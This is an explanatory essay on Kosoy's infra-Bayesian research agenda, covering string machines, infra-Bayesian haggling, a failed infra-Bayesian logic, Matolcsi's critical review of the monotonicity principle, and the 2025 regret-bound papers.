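Kosoy had sketched a way to build large machines from small ones in March 2023. Her string machines are networks of transducers, which are automata that read input and produce output. A string machine can also build and run another string machine, so its memory is not fixed. But the sketch did not prevent the output from growing exponentially. If each transducer in a chain of a thousand writes out its input twice, the chain turns one symbol into 2^1000 symbols.

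Çataltepe and Kosoy (2024), in *Time complexity for deterministic string machines*, made the definitions precise and added a way to keep track of size. They give every input and output a whole number, its degree, and require that joining two pieces never produces a degree larger than the sum of theirs. Transducers that respect these degrees are called filtered. If a filtered transducer has finitely many output states, then under a mild condition on its inputs, the degree of its output is at most

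a × (degree of the main input) + b × (largest degree among the other inputs) + c,

where a, b and c depend only on the transducer. In a fixed network, the total amount that the transducers have to read therefore grows only linearly with the size of the input.

Their main result is that, as a chain gets longer, the total stays polynomial in the number N of transducers if c grows at most polynomially, a + b stays below a fixed limit, and a + b exceeds 1 for only about log N of the transducers. The last condition matters most. In a chain of a thousand transducers, it allows around ten to double their input, which multiplies the size by 1,024, roughly the length of the chain.

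Çataltepe and Kosoy describe their results as elementary. The results bound how much the transducers read, so bounding the running time also requires knowing how long each transducer takes. They left open how to measure the length of a machine's description in a way that also limits its running time when it builds and runs other machines. They found that a simple network can reverse a word, by writing each new letter in front of the previous ones, but cannot then compare the word with its reversal letter by letter to check whether it is a palindrome. Still, the project turned Kosoy's sketch into definitions and theorems that others could use.

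### Haggling

*Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which another scholar expanded from Kosoy's draft, is about how learning agents might come to cooperate. Its main example is the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. They get 2 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 3 and the other player gets nothing. An infra-Bayesian agent can guarantee itself at least 1 per round by always defecting. Showing that two such agents will reach 2 is much harder, because each is learning about an opponent that is also learning.

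In the proposed algorithm, each agent has a finite list of hypotheses about the other player. A hypothesis specifies which moves the other player might make in each situation, without giving them probabilities. The agent starts with hypotheses under which it would get a high reward. It plays the best strategy for its current hypothesis and drops that hypothesis if the other player makes a move it rules out. One hypothesis allows every move, so the agent never runs out of hypotheses.

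In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent begins by assuming that it can exploit the other for nearly 3 per round. Both defect and discover that they were wrong. As they discard their more ambitious hypotheses, they lower their demands. Similar agents should come down to about 2 each. If one agent has far fewer ambitious hypotheses, it gives in sooner, and both may well end up with 1.

The agents also have to start cooperating at the same time. To achieve this, the scholar relies on hypotheses that work like passwords. Under each one, the other player will cooperate once the agent has played a particular sequence of moves, and will keep cooperating as long as the agent does. If both agents try enough passwords of different lengths, they should eventually each finish one in the same round.

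The scholar proved that if one of an agent's hypotheses is true, a sufficiently patient agent earns at least the reward it can guarantee under that hypothesis. A second proposition extends this to lists of hypotheses that grow with the agent's patience until they include every hypothesis of this kind. The agent must always be able to return to the starting situation, which excludes an opponent that never forgives a defection.

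These propositions are about a single agent, and the scholar offers only conjectures about what happens when several agents use the algorithm. An outcome is Pareto-optimal if no player can do better without another doing worse. The scholar conjectures that if a game has only one Pareto-optimal outcome, players will find it as long as they give enough weight to passwords. For other two-player games, the scholar conjectures that either the players will end up close to a Pareto-optimal outcome or one of them will get only what it could have guaranteed itself.

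Kosoy later reviewed the post, admitting that she was hardly impartial. She thought its ideas were new and might be key to understanding how agents interact, but that the argument was informal and there was "not even a rigorous conjecture at present". Anyone who continues this work will first have to formulate one.

### The search for a logic

*Infra-Bayesian Logic* is probably by scholars in Kosoy's first cohort, since it dates from when the programme was still called SERI MATS. AIXI measures the simplicity of a hypothesis by the length of a program. An infra-Bayesian version would need a language for hypotheses that leave part of the world unspecified, so that their length in that language could measure their simplicity. Kosoy had outlined such a logic and noted some problems with it, and the scholars tried to fix them.

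In this logic, each statement corresponds to a generalised credal set. "A and B" corresponds to the overlap of the two sets, and "A or B" to the smallest closed convex set containing both. The scholars wanted a higher-order logic, in which statements can be about other statements as well as about the world. Their first attempt required operations such as "and" to be continuous, meaning a slight change to A or B changes the result only slightly.

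But "and" is not continuous. Let A be the statement that a table is exactly 100 centimetres long, and B the statement that it is longer than that by some tiny amount. A and B contradict each other however small the amount is, but when it reaches zero they become the same statement, and "A and B" jumps from a contradiction to A. The scholars tried several alternatives, including allowing discontinuous operations, and found none that worked. They could not tell whether the obstacle was mostly technical or a sign of a deeper problem.

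A weaker version that covers only finite sets and excludes statements about statements still works. When there are finitely many possibilities, one cannot gradually turn into another, so jumps like the one with the table do not occur. The scholars used this version to describe, for instance, a system that switches between two states but misses its target by an unknown amount. It cannot be extended to statements about statements in the obvious way, because even the possible statements about a single coin form an infinite set.

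The scholars also mention another way to build an infra-Bayesian AIXI, using the length of programs that can consult an outside source of answers, so their failure does not rule one out. Few journals would publish a list of constructions that don't work, but anyone who returns to Kosoy's idea can use this one to avoid repeating the same attempts.

### What became of the scholars

Kosoy wrote in October 2023 that one scholar from her Winter 2022 cohort, whom she did not name, held a long-term position working on the agenda. She added that the cohort's most impressive work was still unpublished. There appears to be no public record of what most of her other scholars did next.

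Results from Kosoy's 2025 and 2026 PIBBSS fellows do not appear to be public either. In her 2026 call, she used her MATS scholars' projects as examples of how complex applicants' projects would be, although she had mentored at PIBBSS the previous summer. It is also not known whether any of the 2026 fellows has been offered paid work at CORAL.

### Matolcsi's review

David Matolcsi, one of Kosoy's own scholars, wrote the critical review that MATS showed to applicants. He wrote it towards the end of three and a half months in her stream. He had applied because he was trained in pure mathematics and the stream's work was the alignment research closest to what he knew. He had met other mathematicians who became convinced that alignment was important and then turned to infra-Bayesianism because it was the most mathematical proposal available.

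Matolcsi came to think this was a poor way to choose a research topic, and compared himself to a man with only a hammer who is desperately looking for nails. He did not think the comparison applied to Kosoy, who he believed would switch to programming or philosophy if she thought it would help more. Her admission criteria cannot easily screen out the people he had in mind, since someone can be good at mathematics and serious about alignment but still choose the agenda mainly because it suits their training.

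He was mainly disappointed to find definitions, theory-building and some conjectures in Kosoy and Appel's posts, rather than solutions. The posts open with important problems, followed by long stretches of mathematics, so he had assumed that the mathematics solved a large part of them. He could very rarely point to a good property that someone had proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI. In retrospect this did not surprise him, because the problems were hard and basically only two people had worked on them for a few years. His more technical post, *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism*, examines what the theory guarantees when realizability fails. He concluded that it does improve on classical learning theory, but that it is unclear by how much.

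He therefore advised newcomers to read about the open problems, choose one they found important and try to develop their own framework before studying Kosoy's. He expected that most would not get far, but that they would then understand much better why she had made her choices. With so little evidence for infra-Bayesianism, he saw its promise as one smart person's guess against another's. He regretted not spending at least a few weeks on the problems in his own way. He recommended that people interested in realizability spend less time working alone, because they might learn something from the existing theory in that area.

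One of Matolcsi's technical objections helps explain why he wanted newcomers to think independently. Infra-Bayesian physicalism, Kosoy's theory of agents that are part of a physical world, implies the monotonicity principle, which says that the agent cannot give anything a negative value. Such an agent would create a hell in which people suffer for eons in return for an ice cream, because it gives the ice cream some value and the suffering none. In *Infra-Bayesianism naturally leads to the monotonicity principle*, Matolcsi argued that the problem follows from infra-Bayesianism itself under some reasonable extra assumptions, not just from physicalism. Kosoy was already thinking in infra-Bayesian terms when she developed physicalism, so someone who started from the same questions without that background might avoid the flaw.

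Matolcsi also doubted that real AI systems would be close enough to any ideal agent for such a theory to help align them, and planned to look into other approaches first.

His advice is hard to follow during a fellowship, because a few weeks spent alone would take up a large part of a ten-week programme, with little use of the mentor. It makes more sense for people who have not yet applied, and they would also find out whether they care about the problems or only like the mathematics.

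### Kosoy's replies

Kosoy knew that the monotonicity principle was a serious problem. Matolcsi reports her suggestion that in a finite universe, creating a hell would use up room the agent could have used for a heaven. He did not find this reassuring. She accepted that her arguments on such questions might be completely wrong, but thought that working out the mathematics was usually a better way to understand these questions than "lots of philosophical hand-waving".

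In the comments, Kosoy defended infra-Bayesianism's record on Newcomb's problem and similar games against a predictor. Matolcsi had praised this record, but another reader objected that the theory only produced results its designers had built in. Kosoy replied that the right comparison is between agents that learn. An ordinary reinforcement learner that plays such games repeatedly does not always learn to get the best reward, while an infra-Bayesian agent provably does if the game meets a condition called pseudocausality.

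Roughly, this condition excludes games in which the reward depends on what the agent would do after seeing something the rules make impossible. Kosoy argued that a learner should not be expected to succeed at those games. If it sees something that a hypothesis rules out, it has to discard the hypothesis, and then it no longer has a reason to follow the strategy based on it.

This is a property of the kind Matolcsi had rarely found, but Kosoy acknowledged that it describes what an agent should achieve without providing an algorithm. For algorithms with reasonably good regret bounds, she pointed to earlier work by Tian and colleagues, who had studied zero-sum games for other reasons, and to her own forthcoming paper.

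### The regret bounds of 2025

That paper grew out of her master's thesis and appeared in the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* in July 2025. In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy (2025) returns to the gambler with several slot machines, but gives each machine a fixed, unknown credal set instead of fixed odds. On every pull, an adversary can choose any distribution in the set. For hypotheses with a suitable linear form, she proves that regret over T pulls grows no faster than roughly √T.

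Regret here means how far the gambler falls short of the best reward they could have guaranteed. In the earlier coin example, an agent that takes the sure 0.4 has no regret, even if the bet would have earned more.

*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025), a Conference on Learning Theory paper, developed a much more general theory that covers any class of hypotheses that assign a credal set to each decision. One of its examples is a household robot. Fixed probabilities can describe the robot's movements and the objects it handles fairly well, but not the people around it, who may also react to what it did earlier. The robot can learn the predictable part and prepare for the worst case in the rest.

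Appel and Kosoy's algorithm estimates how the world responds to each decision, using a method that imitates a prediction market. It then makes a choice that should lead to little regret if the true hypothesis is close to the estimate, and should help to correct the estimate if it is far away. They measure how hard it is to make such choices for a given class of hypotheses, and use the measure to prove upper and lower bounds on regret. The bounds do not quite match, but they determine for which classes regret can grow like a power of T with an exponent below 1.

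They also improved two existing bounds. For Kosoy's slot machines, the regret bound now grows in proportion to the dimension of the class of hypotheses instead of its square. For reinforcement learning in separate episodes, with S states, A actions and H steps per episode, the bound over T episodes changed from about H² × (SAT²)^(1/3) to about H × √(S³AT). The new bound grows more slowly with the number of episodes but faster with the number of states, so it can take many episodes to become smaller than the old one. With 100 states, two actions and ten steps per episode, and ignoring constants and logarithms, it takes about 200 million.

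Neither paper offers a computationally efficient algorithm. Kosoy suspects that one exists for the slot machines and that nobody has got around to finding it. Her post about the thesis, *Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits*, presents the work as a toy-model test showing that infra-Bayesian learning does not require hopelessly large amounts of data. She says it is still an open question whether such linear models will matter in the final theory.

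Matolcsi ended his review hoping that someone would report in a year or two on whether the agenda had produced better performance guarantees, more satisfying answers about agents that are part of their world, and an alternative to physicalism without the monotonicity principle. The 2025 papers clearly provide better guarantees, in the form of the concrete theorems he had found lacking, about agents whose hypotheses leave much of the world open. They do not remove the monotonicity principle. Because the agent in the reinforcement learning result starts afresh after every episode, they also do not deal with irreversible mistakes, which he considered AIXI's most serious shortcoming.

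Someone who wants to work on realizability now has a good reason to learn the existing theory first, and Gelb's introduction makes that much easier than it was for Matolcsi. Matolcsi's advice to try one's own approach first is still reasonable for someone working on irreversible mistakes or on agents that can count suffering as bad.
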